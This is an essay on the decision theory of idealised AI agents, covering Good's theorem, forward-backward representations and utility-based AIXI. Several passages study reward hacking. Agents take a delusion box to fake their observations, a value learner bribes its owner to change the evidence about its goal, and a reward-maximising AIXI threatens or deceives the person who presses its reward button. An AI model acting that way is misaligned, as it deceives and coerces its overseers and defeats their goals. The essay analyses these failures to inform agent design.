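Good assumed that the observation is free. If opening the box uses up two paperclips from the agent's existing stock, the agent that wants more should leave the box shut, because 7.6 − 2 is less than 6. The agent that wants fewer would be happy to lose them. Whether information is free therefore depends on U, and an observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can't always tell whether its refusal to look is a mistake.

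Some goals make ignorance valuable in itself. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The reader prefers the novel for its suspense, and can find out who the villain is before choosing. Finding out would spoil the novel and leave only the biography worth reading, so the reader should decline. A paperclip-making agent could also value not knowing. If U is the number of paperclips plus 3 for not having looked, then choosing A without looking is worth 9 and looking is worth only 7.6. Backward induction gives the right answer, because U is defined over whole histories, which include whether the agent looked. But Good's theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that each action has the same utility before and after the observation.

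An agent might even want to believe something, for example that the box contains steel, whether or not it is true. This agent would have a reason to avoid evidence, and perhaps to deceive itself, but it would still need accurate beliefs about which methods of self-deception work.

Other people's reactions can also leave an agent worse off for gathering information. Suppose the owner of the box swaps any steel for copper as soon as someone asks to look. If the agent that wants more paperclips looks, it finds copper, chooses B and makes 4, when it could have expected 6 by choosing A without looking. The agent that wants fewer benefits from the swap, because it finds copper, chooses A and makes none. Backward induction handles both agents correctly if the probabilities P(o | h, a) include the owner's reaction.

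The essay on counterexamples also describes a case in which the other party has already acted. A reliable predictor has filled a black box and a white box. If she predicted that the agent would look out of the window to check for rain, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she predicted that it would not look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box and expects $1. If it looks, it becomes confident that she predicted this, so it takes the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by its earlier probabilities. This calculation follows causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about. The weather doesn't affect the money, but looking gives the agent evidence about the boxes and leads it to a choice that, before looking, it expects to be worse.

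Neth objects to a less obvious assumption in Good's proof, that the agent is certain it will revise its probabilities correctly after the observation. Neth argues that no agent should be certain of this, since it might, for example, suffer brain damage. In the box example, suppose the agent fears that looking will confuse it and make it choose B on finding steel and A on finding copper. Confusion would reduce its expected number of paperclips from 7.6 to 2.4. If the chance of confusion is above about 31%, the agent should not look. The agent that wants fewer paperclips has the same threshold.

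Agents with vague goals are an exception too. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem does not extend to imprecise beliefs or desires under the plausible existing theories of how to choose with them. The theorem may therefore not hold for an agent that has no view about how many paperclips a poem is worth, a problem that an agent with a precise exchange rate avoids even if the rate is monstrous.

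### Controllers that accept a reward while running

Backward induction requires the probabilities in advance and must be rerun from scratch whenever U changes, which is too slow for a robot that receives a new task every few minutes. Agents with no fixed model of the world need a more general construction, but in a single fixed environment, a controller can learn most of what it needs before anyone specifies the task. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced one of its main methods, the forward-backward (FB) representation.

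FB takes a Markov reward as its input, so it can pursue the goals that no Markov reward expresses, such as one round and one square shift, only if someone adds the missing memory to the state. Within that class, it exploits the fact that the value of a policy depends on two separate things, how often the policy leads to each situation and how much reward each situation carries. Let M(s, a, s′, a′) be the expected number of times that an agent which starts in state s with action a, and then follows a given policy, will take action a′ in state s′. Later visits count for less, by a discount factor γ at each step. The value of starting with a is then

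Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′, a′) × r(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over all pairs of s′ and a′, and r is the reward.

Suppose that turning left leads on average to 3 uses of a paperclip press and 1 use of a paperclip shredder, while turning right leads to 1 use of the press and 4 of the shredder. With a reward of 1 for each use of the press and −1 for each use of the shredder, left is worth 2 and right is worth −3. Swapping the rewards makes left worth −2 and right worth 3, but the average number of uses stays the same. A controller can therefore learn these averages without knowing which reward it will receive.

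Visit counts belong to a particular policy, though, and the best policy depends on the reward. Touati and Ollivier deal with this by learning a whole family of policies at once, one for each vector z of d numbers. Two neural networks, F and B, each output d numbers. F describes where the agent is heading, and B describes how it can reach a given situation. The training has two aims:

- The product F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′), which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, should equal the visit count M under policy z, divided by the frequency of (s′, a′) in the training data.
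- Policy z should take, in each state s, the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z.

The second aim defines policy z, so only the first needs training, which uses no reward. The algorithm draws a random z, a recorded step from one state to the next, and an unrelated situation from the data. It then adjusts F and B so that the predicted visits from the current state match the immediate visit, if there is one, plus γ times the predicted visits from the next state.

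When someone supplies a reward r, the controller converts it into a vector by averaging over the training data:

z_r = average of r(s, a) × B(s, a)

To act in state s, it takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z_r) · z_r. If training was perfect, this product equals Σ M × r, because the frequencies in the average cancel those in the first aim. The product is then the true value of taking action a and following policy z_r afterwards. Policy z_r always takes the action with the largest value, so no change to a single action can improve it, and in this setting that makes it optimal.

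Many tasks don't need the average. The user can send the agent to a place by setting z to that place's B vector, and can make it avoid another place on the way by subtracting a multiple of the other place's B vector. Adding the B vectors of two places sends the agent to whichever is nearer.

### Which rewards a finite representation loses

A reward over a thousand situations consists of a thousand numbers, but z has only d. If d is less than a thousand, different rewards must share the same z. Suppose the press and the shredder stand side by side, the data include both equally often, and a coarse representation gives them the same B vector. A reward of 1 for pressing and −1 for shredding then averages to z = 0, and so does the opposite reward. The controller therefore treats these two opposite goals alike and assigns every action the same value under both. Touati and Ollivier write that the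 method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero.

Touati and Ollivier's method tends to keep broad patterns and blur local detail. In a maze with d = 25, the agent often stopped right beside its goal, and with d = 75 the blurring was much weaker. Whether a goal survives the blurring doesn't depend on how reasonable it is. A controller might keep the pointless goal of staying in the left half of a room but lose the sensible goal of putting a key in a lock. Designers who know which features matter can train B on those alone. For the video game Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier used only the player's position, which allows any reward that depends on position alone and excludes all others.

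*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that the dimension d of an exact representation must be at least the number of state-action pairs. A grid with 100 squares and four actions needs 400 dimensions, and an environment with continuous positions needs infinitely many. The paper also proves that with any smaller d, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the predicted values. These errors may be less serious than they sound, because errors do harm when they change the agent's action, and multiplying a reward by a thousand multiplies its error by a thousand without changing which policy is best.

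The 2021 paper gives a more encouraging bound. If the error in the visit counts averages at most ε for a given reward's policy, the policy falls short of the best by at most 3ε times the largest total that such rewards can produce. An average error of 0.01 therefore means a loss of at most 3% of that maximum. The two results are compatible because the bound applies to rewards for which the approximation is good, and a finite representation cannot be good for all of them. For rewards that are weighted sums of the learned features, *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the guarantee of optimality but adds that in practice quality depends on d and on how much of the environment the training data cover.

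### Results

Touati and Ollivier tested FB in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm, and in Ms. Pacman, where the goals were 148 reachable positions on the screen. Performance rose with d, and at the best setting FB matched methods built specifically for reaching goals. The same trained agents also reached targets while avoiding forbidden areas that the researchers added after training, and went to the nearer of two targets. The goal-reaching methods could not do these tasks without retraining. For these harder tasks, Touati and Ollivier show example trajectories but report no success rates.

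Later work found that training is fragile. F and the policies depend on each other, so each changes while the other is being learned. Zheng and colleagues trained FB in a world with just three states, where they could calculate the right answers. After 100,000 training steps, its visit estimates were still off by 0.04. Changing the zero point and unit of the rewards, as with utilities, should also leave the agent's preferences among actions unchanged, but this was not quite true of FB's predictions.

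Their alternative, one-step FB, learns visit counts only for the policy that collected the data. Its errors in the same world fell to one ten-millionth or less. One-step FB has an easier target, though, so the comparison is not quite like for like. It finds the action that would be best if the agent then returned to the policy that collected the data, which may not be the best action overall.

They then compared seven methods on ten groups of simulated tasks, each with four or five different rewards. One was TD-JEPA (Bagatella and colleagues, 2025), which learns to predict its own internal description of future states, according to *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026). Higher scores in the table are better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

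| Tasks | FB (2021) | TD-JEPA (2025) | One-step FB (2026) | Best of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (two-legged body) | 400 | 316 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah (running body) | 271 | 185 | 378 | 378 |
| Quadruped (four-legged body) | 246 | 461 | 645 | 645 |
| Jaco (robot arm) | 10 | 13 | 22 | 23 |
| Ant in a large maze | 25 | 14 | 30 | 34 |
| Ant in a maze with teleporters | 16 | 4 | 11 | 29 |
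| Moving one cube | 2 | 8 | 3 | 30 |
| Handling several objects | 6 | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| Moving one cube, from images | 12 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Handling several objects, from images | 13 | 11 | 16 | 16 |

In the table, one-step FB scored 1.4 times as high as FB on average, though the paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 24%. Quadruped and Jaco account for about two-thirds of the gain in the table. On Walker, the difference between the two methods is smaller than the variation between training runs. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented every method because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on these benchmarks, so the TD-JEPA figures are theirs rather than those its inventors reported.

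No method was best on every task, and the choice of reward mattered as much as the choice of method. One-step FB did well when reward was available throughout a movement and badly in the mazes and on the cube, where reward comes only from reaching a goal. Zheng and colleagues suspect that a reward confined to one goal gives the controller too little information, since z then comes from a single B vector. Two methods that explicitly learn distances to goals did better on those tasks.

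Poor features can also cause failures. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) examines controllers that learn features by predicting the next state, and finds that these features can collapse, which leads to poor performance on later tasks. *ABI* (2026) keeps the reward-free representation but trains no policy of its own. It uses the representation to score short sequences of actions from existing policies, then either picks the best candidate or adjusts the actions to raise the score. If it only picks, its behaviour under a new goal is limited to what those policies already propose.

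## AIXI with a general utility function

Each procedure described so far works in a single environment, which someone has described in advance or the controller can explore. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, removes that restriction. It is backward induction with probabilities from a mixture of every environment a computer program could produce. Hutter's agent maximises a reward it receives from outside. Later researchers replaced the reward with a utility function, which was harder than changing a symbol in the formula.

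### How AIXI works

As before, the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations at each step. In Hutter's version, every observation includes a reward.

A hypothesis about the environment is a program q that reads the agent's actions and prints the observations that follow. AIXI considers every such program, including those in which the current reward depends on an action from a thousand steps ago. Each program gets the weight 2^(−|q|), where |q| is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. Because no valid program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1.

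Suppose a machine has made a paperclip on each of its first three runs. A 20-bit program prints "paperclip" after every run. A 30-bit program prints "paperclip" three times and then "jam" forever. Both programs fit the history, but the shorter one has 2¹⁰ (1,024) times the weight. The agent discards the longer program if the fourth run produces a paperclip, or the shorter one, despite its greater weight, if the run produces a jam.

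The weight of a history h is the total weight of the programs that fit it:

ξ(h) = Σ 2^(−|q|), summed over every q that prints h's observations when given h's actions

For an agent that lives for m steps, Alex Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, writes Hutter's rule for choosing the action at step k as

aₖ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(h)

Each "max" runs over the actions available at one step, each Σ runs over the observations that could follow, and h is the whole history up to step m. The first operation is an argmax because the agent needs the action itself, not only its value. Dividing the weights by the total weight of the programs that fit the past would turn them into probabilities, but the formula can leave that total out because it is the same for every action.

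AIXI has no separate rule for exploring. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that the formula implicitly balances exploring against collecting reward. A plan to test an unfamiliar machine also includes what the agent would do after each result, as the plan to look in the box of wire did in the earlier example. Hutter proved that no policy has a higher expected reward under the mixture than AIXI's.

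### What "universal" means

The word "universal" refers to the class of environments. For every computable environment, the mixture contains a program that describes it and starts with a positive weight.

This limits how often the agent can be badly surprised. Suppose the true environment is a deterministic 500-bit program. The programs that fit the history start with a total weight of at most 1. Whenever the agent sees something to which it gave a probability of one half or less, that total falls by at least half. It can never fall below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, because the true program always fits, so the agent can have at most 500 such surprises, however long it lives. The guarantee covers only the results of actions the agent takes, so it may never learn about a machine it never tries.

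AIXI considers only computable hypotheses, but it is not itself computable, so no hypothesis can contain an exact copy of the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) starts from the failures this causes when an agent is part of the world it is predicting. The weights on the hypotheses depend on the programming language used to write them, and a badly chosen language can make the agent behave badly for a very long time.

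This sense of "universal" does not concern goals. An owner can set AIXI almost any task by choosing when to reward it, but the agent maximises the reward itself. Anja Heinisch gives an example in *universal agents and utility functions* (2012). If a man named Bob rewards the agent by pressing a button, the agent may serve Bob's goals, but it may also threaten him, deceive him, or get someone else to press the button, because all of these raise the reward.

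### Earlier attempts to replace the reward

Ring and Orseau (2011) studied four agents patterned on AIXI that differ only in what they maximise. The first maximises reward. The second tries to reach a goal as soon as possible, and its observations determine whether it has succeeded. The third tries to predict its next observation correctly. The fourth seeks knowledge, and its utility for a history h at a fixed final step is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the probability the agent originally assigned to the observations in h.

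The last formula rewards the agent for ending up in a history it thought unlikely. If the hypotheses are deterministic programs, this rewards it for ruling out hypotheses, because ρ(h) is the total weight of those that remain. Suppose one experiment splits the hypotheses into two groups of equal weight that predict different results, and another has a result on which all of them agree. The first leaves half the weight, for a utility of −0.5, and the second leaves all of it, for a utility of −1, so the agent prefers the first. It would also value watching coin tosses, because any particular long run of heads and tails is improbable.

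Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, places all four agents in one framework, where a utility function gives each finite history a number between 0 and 1 and the agent takes the discounted sum of these numbers. Heinisch instead gives a single utility to the whole history. Her version includes Hutter's, because U can be the sum of the rewards in the history. She calls specifying such a function strictly harder than giving rewards, since the designer has to write down U before the agent starts, while Bob can decide on each reward as he goes.

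In this setting, expected utility may be undefined if the utility function has no upper limit. A program 20 bits longer than another has about a millionth of its weight, but it can describe a number of paperclips far more than a million times as large, so the contributions to expected utility can grow without end as the programs get longer. Peter de Blanc proved that, under some further assumptions, an unbounded utility function makes every policy's expected utility undefined. Mennen avoids the problem by assuming that U is bounded.

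### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Wyeth and Hutter give the most general treatment so far in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They allow hypotheses that assign probabilities to observations, and weight each hypothesis ν by 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. The main difficulty is that some of these programs stop making predictions. A program might predict the first 50 observations and then run forever without predicting the 51st. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so the weighted mixture of hypotheses has to include them.

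As a result, the probabilities of the next observations can add up to less than 1. Suppose that after some history the mixture gives a probability of 0.5 to a paperclip, 0.3 to a jam, and nothing to anything else. The remaining 0.2 belongs to hypotheses that have stopped predicting. Probabilities with such a gap form a semimeasure, and the missing 0.2 is the semimeasure loss. If a paperclip has a utility of 10 and a jam has a utility of 2, the expected utility of the action depends on how the agent treats the 0.2.

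One interpretation is that 0.2 is the probability that the interaction ends, which researchers usually call death. The history is then unfinished, and U must assign it a value. If that value is 0, the action's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 5.6.

Another reading is that the 0.2 represents ignorance. The world will continue, but the stopped hypotheses give no information about what will happen. The true probability of a paperclip could then be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. A cautious agent can value the action by its worst case, which assigns all of the missing 0.2 to the jam and gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.

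The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, computes this worst case directly. For a utility function that is never negative, it is

∫ ν(U ≥ b) db, taken over all b from 0 upwards

where ν(U ≥ b) is the probability that the agent can count on for a utility of at least b. In the example, the agent is certain to get at least 2 and can count on a probability of 0.5 for the other 8, so the total is 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6. Wyeth and Hutter show that the integral equals an ordinary expected utility in which each unfinished history has the utility of its worst possible continuation.

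A third option, which follows a proposal by Ray Solomonoff, ignores the stopped hypotheses and scales up the rest. Here, dividing 5.6 by 0.8 gives 7. If the alternative were a safe action worth 6.5, only an agent that rescaled would take the risk.

### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the standard treatment with an environment that has two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t), so the first is multiplied by 1/2 and the second by 1/4.

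An agent that always takes action 1 never terminates and gets

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

An agent that always takes action 2 receives the reward at step t only if it has survived t times, which has a probability of 2^(−t). Its expected total is

2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

The standard value function counts only the rewards received before termination, so the agent should always take action 1.

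Now suppose the agent treats the missing probability as ignorance. No reward in this environment is lower than 1, so the worst continuation of an unfinished history gives a reward of 1 at every step. An agent that always takes action 2 is therefore sure of at least 1 per step, which contributes 1 to the total value. It also gets an extra 1 at step t with probability 2^(−t), which adds 1/3. The worst-case value is therefore 4/3, which reverses the choice. Wyeth and Hutter say only that it is higher than 2/3.

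| Policy | Missing probability read as death | Missing probability read as ignorance, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Worst-case reasoning makes the agent bolder here because the worst outcome of surviving in this environment is better than death. If a reward of 0 were possible, the worst continuation would give no reward, and the two columns would match. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the columns always match when rewards are never negative and can be 0.

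The two readings also differ when rewards are negative. If we subtract 3 from every reward in the perilous environment, action 1 pays −2 and action 2 pays −1. On the death reading, always taking action 1 is then worth −2 and always taking action 2 is worth −1/3, so the agent chooses the action that risks termination. According to Wyeth and Hutter, earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter found suicidal behaviour in agents whose rewards are negative. Adding a constant to the utility of every history still changes no choices, but adding a constant to every reward changes the utility of long histories more than that of short ones.

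An agent that wants fewer paperclips might receive a reward at each step equal to minus the number of paperclips it sees. Termination then ends the penalties, even if the machine keeps making paperclips afterwards. A designer who cares about those later paperclips has to give unfinished histories a lower utility.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the gap left when a hypothesis stops predicting represents death. They also concede that reading the gap as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. If the gap means death, the value of an unfinished history is part of U, so a designer can choose it. If the gap means ignorance and the agent assumes the worst, the pessimism is part of the decision rule and remains when someone replaces U.

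Their definition of utility-based AIXI takes the first approach. The utility function U gives a non-negative number to every history, finite or infinite. Each policy π, together with the mixture, determines a probability distribution P over all these histories, in which a finite history has the probability that the interaction ends there. The value of the policy is its expected utility under this distribution,

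V(π) = ∫ U dP

and the agent follows a policy with the highest value. This covers more goals than the worst-case rule does. Someone could give an unfinished history a higher utility than any of its continuations, for example, and no worst-case rule would reproduce that. The requirement that U be non-negative excludes little, because a designer can add a constant to any function that has a lower limit.

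### Why the utility function must be continuous

Even when every utility is specified, there may be no best policy. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent can act once, at any step it likes. Acting at step t gives it a utility of 1 − 1/t, and never acting gives it 0. Acting at step 10 therefore gives 0.9, and acting at step 100 gives 0.99. Every policy that eventually acts is worse than one that acts a step later, and no policy is worse than never acting.

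Mennen published nearly the same example in 2012. His agent waits at each step because waiting keeps open the possibility of getting closer to 1, so it waits forever and ends up with 0.

The utility function in this example is not continuous. A utility function over histories is continuous if the utilities of two histories get arbitrarily close when the histories agree for long enough. The history in which the agent never acts has a utility of 0. It agrees for 1,000 steps with the history in which the agent acts at step 1,001, which has a utility of about 0.999. The gap grows if the histories agree for longer. Wyeth and Hutter's condition also covers finite histories, so a history that ends after very many steps must have nearly the same utility as an infinite history that matches it up to that point.

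If U is continuous, a best policy exists. The argument starts with a list of policies whose values approach the highest possible value. There are only finitely many first actions, so infinitely many policies on the list share one of them. Of these, infinitely many also share an action after each possible first observation, and so on for every later step. The shared actions make up a single policy. For any number of steps, this policy agrees with policies on the list whose values are arbitrarily close to the highest. Because U is continuous, what happens after enough steps makes almost no difference to the utility, so it reaches the highest value. Wyeth and Hutter only sketch their proofs, but Mennen gave a full proof of a similar result for bounded utility functions on his own version of the agent.

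Continuity excludes some goals that are easy to state. One is the total number of paperclips the agent will ever see, if that total has no limit, because with finitely many actions and observations per step every continuous utility function has a highest value. A capped total also fails the condition, because two histories can be identical for a million steps, with no paperclips, and then one can reach the cap while the other never contains a paperclip. Long-run goals, such as the average number of paperclips per step over all time, fail too.

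A deadline works because two histories that agree until the deadline have the same utility. Discounting also works. If a paperclip seen at step t counts for 2^(−t), everything after step 50 together counts for very little. But discounting changes the goal. With this discount, the agent would rather have one paperclip now than 1,000 ten steps later.

A continuous utility function guarantees that a best policy exists, but some discontinuous functions have one too. Suppose U is 1 if the agent ever sees a paperclip and 0 otherwise. This function is not continuous, but if the agent has a machine that reliably makes paperclips, its best policy is to make one. When there is no best policy, Mennen suggests that the agent choose a small number ε at the start, pick any policy whose value is within ε of the supremum, and follow it forever. With ε = 0.01, the agent in the waiting example could commit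 to acting at step 101.

Whether a goal passes the test does not depend on whether it is strange. The goal of seeing as many paperclips as possible by a deadline passes, and so does the goal of destroying them, but a kind wish for people to be happy in the long run fails.

### Paperclips and pictures of paperclips

Wyeth and Hutter's utility function covers far more goals than a sum of rewards does, but its input is still a history, which contains only the agent's own actions and observations. Suppose the agent sees a warehouse through a camera. If its history would be the same whether the warehouse held a million paperclips or none, U assigns both cases the same value. Such a function can directly express the goal of seeing a million paperclips, but not the goal of making them, unless the agent's history always reveals whether they exist.

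To let their four agents exploit this gap, Ring and Orseau added a delusion box, a device that changes the environment's output before the agent sees it. The agent chooses the box's program as part of its action, so it can make itself see anything.

For the agent that maximises reward, they compare two plans. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it can get without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least p, because if the box exists the agent can show itself the maximum reward at every step. Not using it is worth at most rp + (1 − p), even on the generous assumption that the agent would get full reward if there were no box. The box is therefore the better choice whenever

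p > 1/(2 − r)

If the agent can earn 0.8 without the box, it should use the box once it is more than about 83% sure that the box exists. Exploring can bring its confidence close to 100%. Ring and Orseau make related arguments for the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, but that they don't depend on the agent's prior.

| What the agent wants | What the box offers | Does it use the box? |
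|---|---|---|
| Reward | Maximum reward at every step | Yes |
| An observed goal, as soon as possible | The sight of the goal, at once | Yes |
| Correct predictions | Observations that are easy to predict | Yes |
| Knowledge | Observations it already knows | Not consistently |

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from observations it generates itself, because it can predict them and so they eliminate no hypotheses. Ring and Orseau conclude that only this agent behaves completely as expected. The other three agents make no mistake by their own utility functions when they enter the box. Their designers are disappointed because those functions score observations, and the designers cared about something else.

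U can also depend on the agent's actions, so a designer could subtract utility for using the box. Mennen points out that this requires a perfect description of every way the agent could deceive itself, since the agent would exploit any flaw.

### Learning what the goal is

Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that agents rewarded by humans will change their surroundings to get the reward, whether or not they achieve what the humans wanted. He proposed value learners instead. As *Value learners & wireheading* describes them, these agents have a probability distribution over utility functions and a rule for updating it as their history grows. They score each possible future by averaging over the utility functions, with the probabilities they would have if that future came about:

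value of h = Σ P(U | h) × U(h), summed over the candidate utility functions

Suppose an agent's owner wants either large paperclips or small ones, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. It has time to make 10 large paperclips or 100 small ones. If it asks the owner and makes whichever kind he wants, its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55.

The agent could also bribe the owner to say "small". If its updating rule treats every answer as true, the bribe makes the agent certain that small paperclips are the goal, and it expects a value of 100. A better rule would ignore a bribed answer. Each goal would then keep its probability of 0.5, and making small paperclips would have an expected value of only 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the agent would prefer to ask without a bribe.

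An agent can shift the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats this as a separate problem from manipulating observations to satisfy a fixed utility function. Dewey's proposal helps when the designer doesn't know the right utility function but does know what counts as evidence for it. It doesn't solve the camera problem, because each candidate utility function still scores histories.

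### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard responds to the delusion box by computing utility from the agent's model of the world. He compares this with his own concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and is satisfied that they are reasonably happy. A film of happy dogs would not satisfy him in the same way, because he knows films are make-believe.

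The calculation has two steps. First, the agent finds the model q that best explains its history, which means the one with the largest P(h | q) × ρ(q), where ρ(q) is the prior probability of q. Second, it uses the model to estimate the hidden states of the world, z, and averages their utilities:

U(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Suppose the agent's model estimates that there are 100 paperclips in the warehouse. If the agent hangs a photograph of 10,000 paperclips in front of the camera, a utility function that counts paperclips in the camera images gives a value of 10,000. A utility function that counts paperclips in the model still gives 100, because the agent's history includes hanging the photograph. Hibbard therefore requires the model to explain actions as well as observations.

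He proves that the method works in a small example. The world has three hidden true-or-false variables that follow a repeating pattern, except that one of them has a 1% chance of flipping at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and earns utility by matching the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, which acts as a delusion box. The agent chooses not to, because it would then have to guess from old observations, and the random flips would gradually make its guesses worse.

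Hibbard says he has shown this result only by examples, not for a broad class of agents. The agent's reason to keep observing also depends on the world being unpredictable. In a world without chance, an agent that has learned an accurate model places no extra value on further observations, so it has no reason to avoid the box or to want it.

The method also requires the designer to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests that the designer supply text, pictures or other specifications, which the agent later matches to parts of the model. He accepts that a specification may match nothing, or several things, and that the method will not work in arbitrary environments, but he expects it to work in the physical world, where designers know roughly what to describe. However, if the designer specifies paperclips with photographs, the best match might be whatever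 looks like a paperclip to the camera, and a photograph of a paperclip in front of the lens would then count as a paperclip. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* concludes that utility functions over states do not guarantee that an agent will avoid deluding itself, since some of them directly reward it for doing so.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard acknowledges that errors in the model carry over into the utility function. His answer, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, is that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself trying to dry his hair. That is a fair reply about false beliefs, but it doesn't cover mismatched specifications, because an agent could predict every observation correctly and still have attached the word "paperclip" to the wrong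 part of its model.

### When the model has no paperclips in it

Mennen's proposal is closer to AIXI. He changes the input of the utility function from the history to the program that runs the world, together with the agent's actions. In the AIXI formula, he replaces the sum of rewards with U(q, a) and moves it inside the sum over programs, so that each program contributes

U(q, a) × 2^(−|q|)

where a is the agent's whole sequence of actions. Hanging a photograph in front of the camera now makes no difference to the score unless it changes how many paperclips the program contains. Mennen concludes that the agent is in no danger of deceiving itself in this way. The procedure is still separable, because any bounded utility function that meets his continuity condition can take the place of U.

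U is hard to write because it has to identify the paperclips in every possible program. One program might simulate atoms, another might simulate fields, and a third might compute only the camera's images, without simulating the warehouse. Two programs can print the same observations whatever the agent does, even if only one of them contains paperclips. No observation can distinguish them, so the agent has to rely on their weights. Mennen assumes that U can compute everything that happens in a program and how desirable it is, but he doesn't explain how U would identify a paperclip.

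An agent with a single model has a smaller version of this problem whenever it replaces the model with a better one. Suppose its first model treats a paperclip as a basic kind of object, and its next model contains only atoms. The old utility function then doesn't apply to anything in the new model. De Blanc, who calls this an ontological crisis, suggests translating the goal. The agent looks for a correspondence between the states of the two models that preserves, as well as possible, how actions lead from one state to another. It then gives each new state the utility of the old states it corresponds to.

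A translation of this kind can carry a goal over where the two models describe the same situations, but it gives less guidance about situations the old model couldn't represent. Two correspondences might classify every paperclip the agent has ever handled in the same way but differ on whether a loop of wire ten atoms long is a paperclip. For most agents the difference would hardly matter. But an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would find that the smallest ones take the fewest resources to make, so whether such loops count as paperclips could determine nearly everything it does.

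## What can be computed, and at what cost

AIXI with a utility function is a definition, not a program. How closely a program could follow it depends on whether the program can calculate the utility of a history, calculate the expected utility of a policy, and find the best policy. For a given goal, a program may be able to do some of these but not others.

A program can read only the beginning of a history that never ends. De Blanc therefore counts a utility function as computable if a program can calculate a lower and an upper bound after each step, and the two bounds converge to the true value. The discounted count of paperclips described earlier is computable in this sense, because the most that future paperclips can add to the total shrinks toward zero.

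Suppose U is 1 if the agent ever sees a paperclip and 0 otherwise. A program can output 0 until a paperclip appears and then switch to 1. If none has appeared after a million steps, 0 is still only a lower bound. Such a function is lower semicomputable, which means a program can approximate it from below without necessarily bounding the error. If U is instead 1 when the agent never sees a paperclip, a program can approximate it only from above.

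### Which expected utilities a program can approximate

Even when U is computable, AIXI's expected utilities are not, because its mixture of hypotheses is only lower semicomputable. A program can approximate the mixture by running more and more hypotheses for longer and longer. Each new prediction it finds adds to its probability estimates, so the estimates never decrease.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the highest expected utility is lower semicomputable if U is non-negative and lower semicomputable, and if the agent treats missing probability as ignorance and assumes the worst. In the earlier example, the mixture gave probability 0.5 to a paperclip, worth 10, and 0.3 to a jam, worth 2. Counting the missing 0.2 as a jam gave a worst-case value of 6. If further computation adds 0.1 to the paperclip's probability, the value rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. The estimate never falls, because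 further computation can only move probability from the worst case to outcomes that are at least as good.

Treating the missing probability as death also works for rewards of 0 or more, but it can fail for penalties. Suppose a paperclip is worth −10, a jam −2 and death 0. The first estimate is −5.6, and finding another 0.1 of probability for the paperclip lowers it to −6.6. A program can then approximate the value from above but not, in general, from below. The direction of approximation can therefore differ between an agent that wants fewer paperclips and one that wants more, although a designer can avoid this by making the reward at each step some fixed number minus the paperclips seen.

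Wyeth and Hutter also write that every lower semicomputable U is continuous, which would guarantee a best policy. That claim is false in their own waiting example, where acting at step t is worth 1 − 1/t and never acting is worth 0. A program can output 0 until the agent acts and then output the exact utility, so U is lower semicomputable, but no policy is best. A program can still approximate the highest value from below, even though no policy reaches it.

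### From values to a policy

Suppose a program has shown that running the machine fast is worth at least 6 and running it slowly is worth at least 5.8. It can't yet choose, because running it slowly might turn out to be worth 9. More computing may raise either lower bound, and without upper bounds the program can never safely stop.

The program could instead output the action that currently looks best and keep revising its choice. If the two values differ, it eventually settles on the better action, though no observer can tell when this has happened. A quantity is limit computable if a program can reach it by successive guesses that settle at some unknown time. If the two values are exactly equal, the estimates may overtake each other forever, so the program may never settle on an action, even though either would be fine.

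The program can eventually stop switching if it accepts a small loss in value. It changes its chosen action only when another looks better by some fixed margin, so the endless small reversals no longer affect its choice. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this kind of tolerance to build a version of AIXI that is limit computable and always comes within ε of the best value, for any ε above 0. The tolerance can shrink towards zero over the agent's lifetime.

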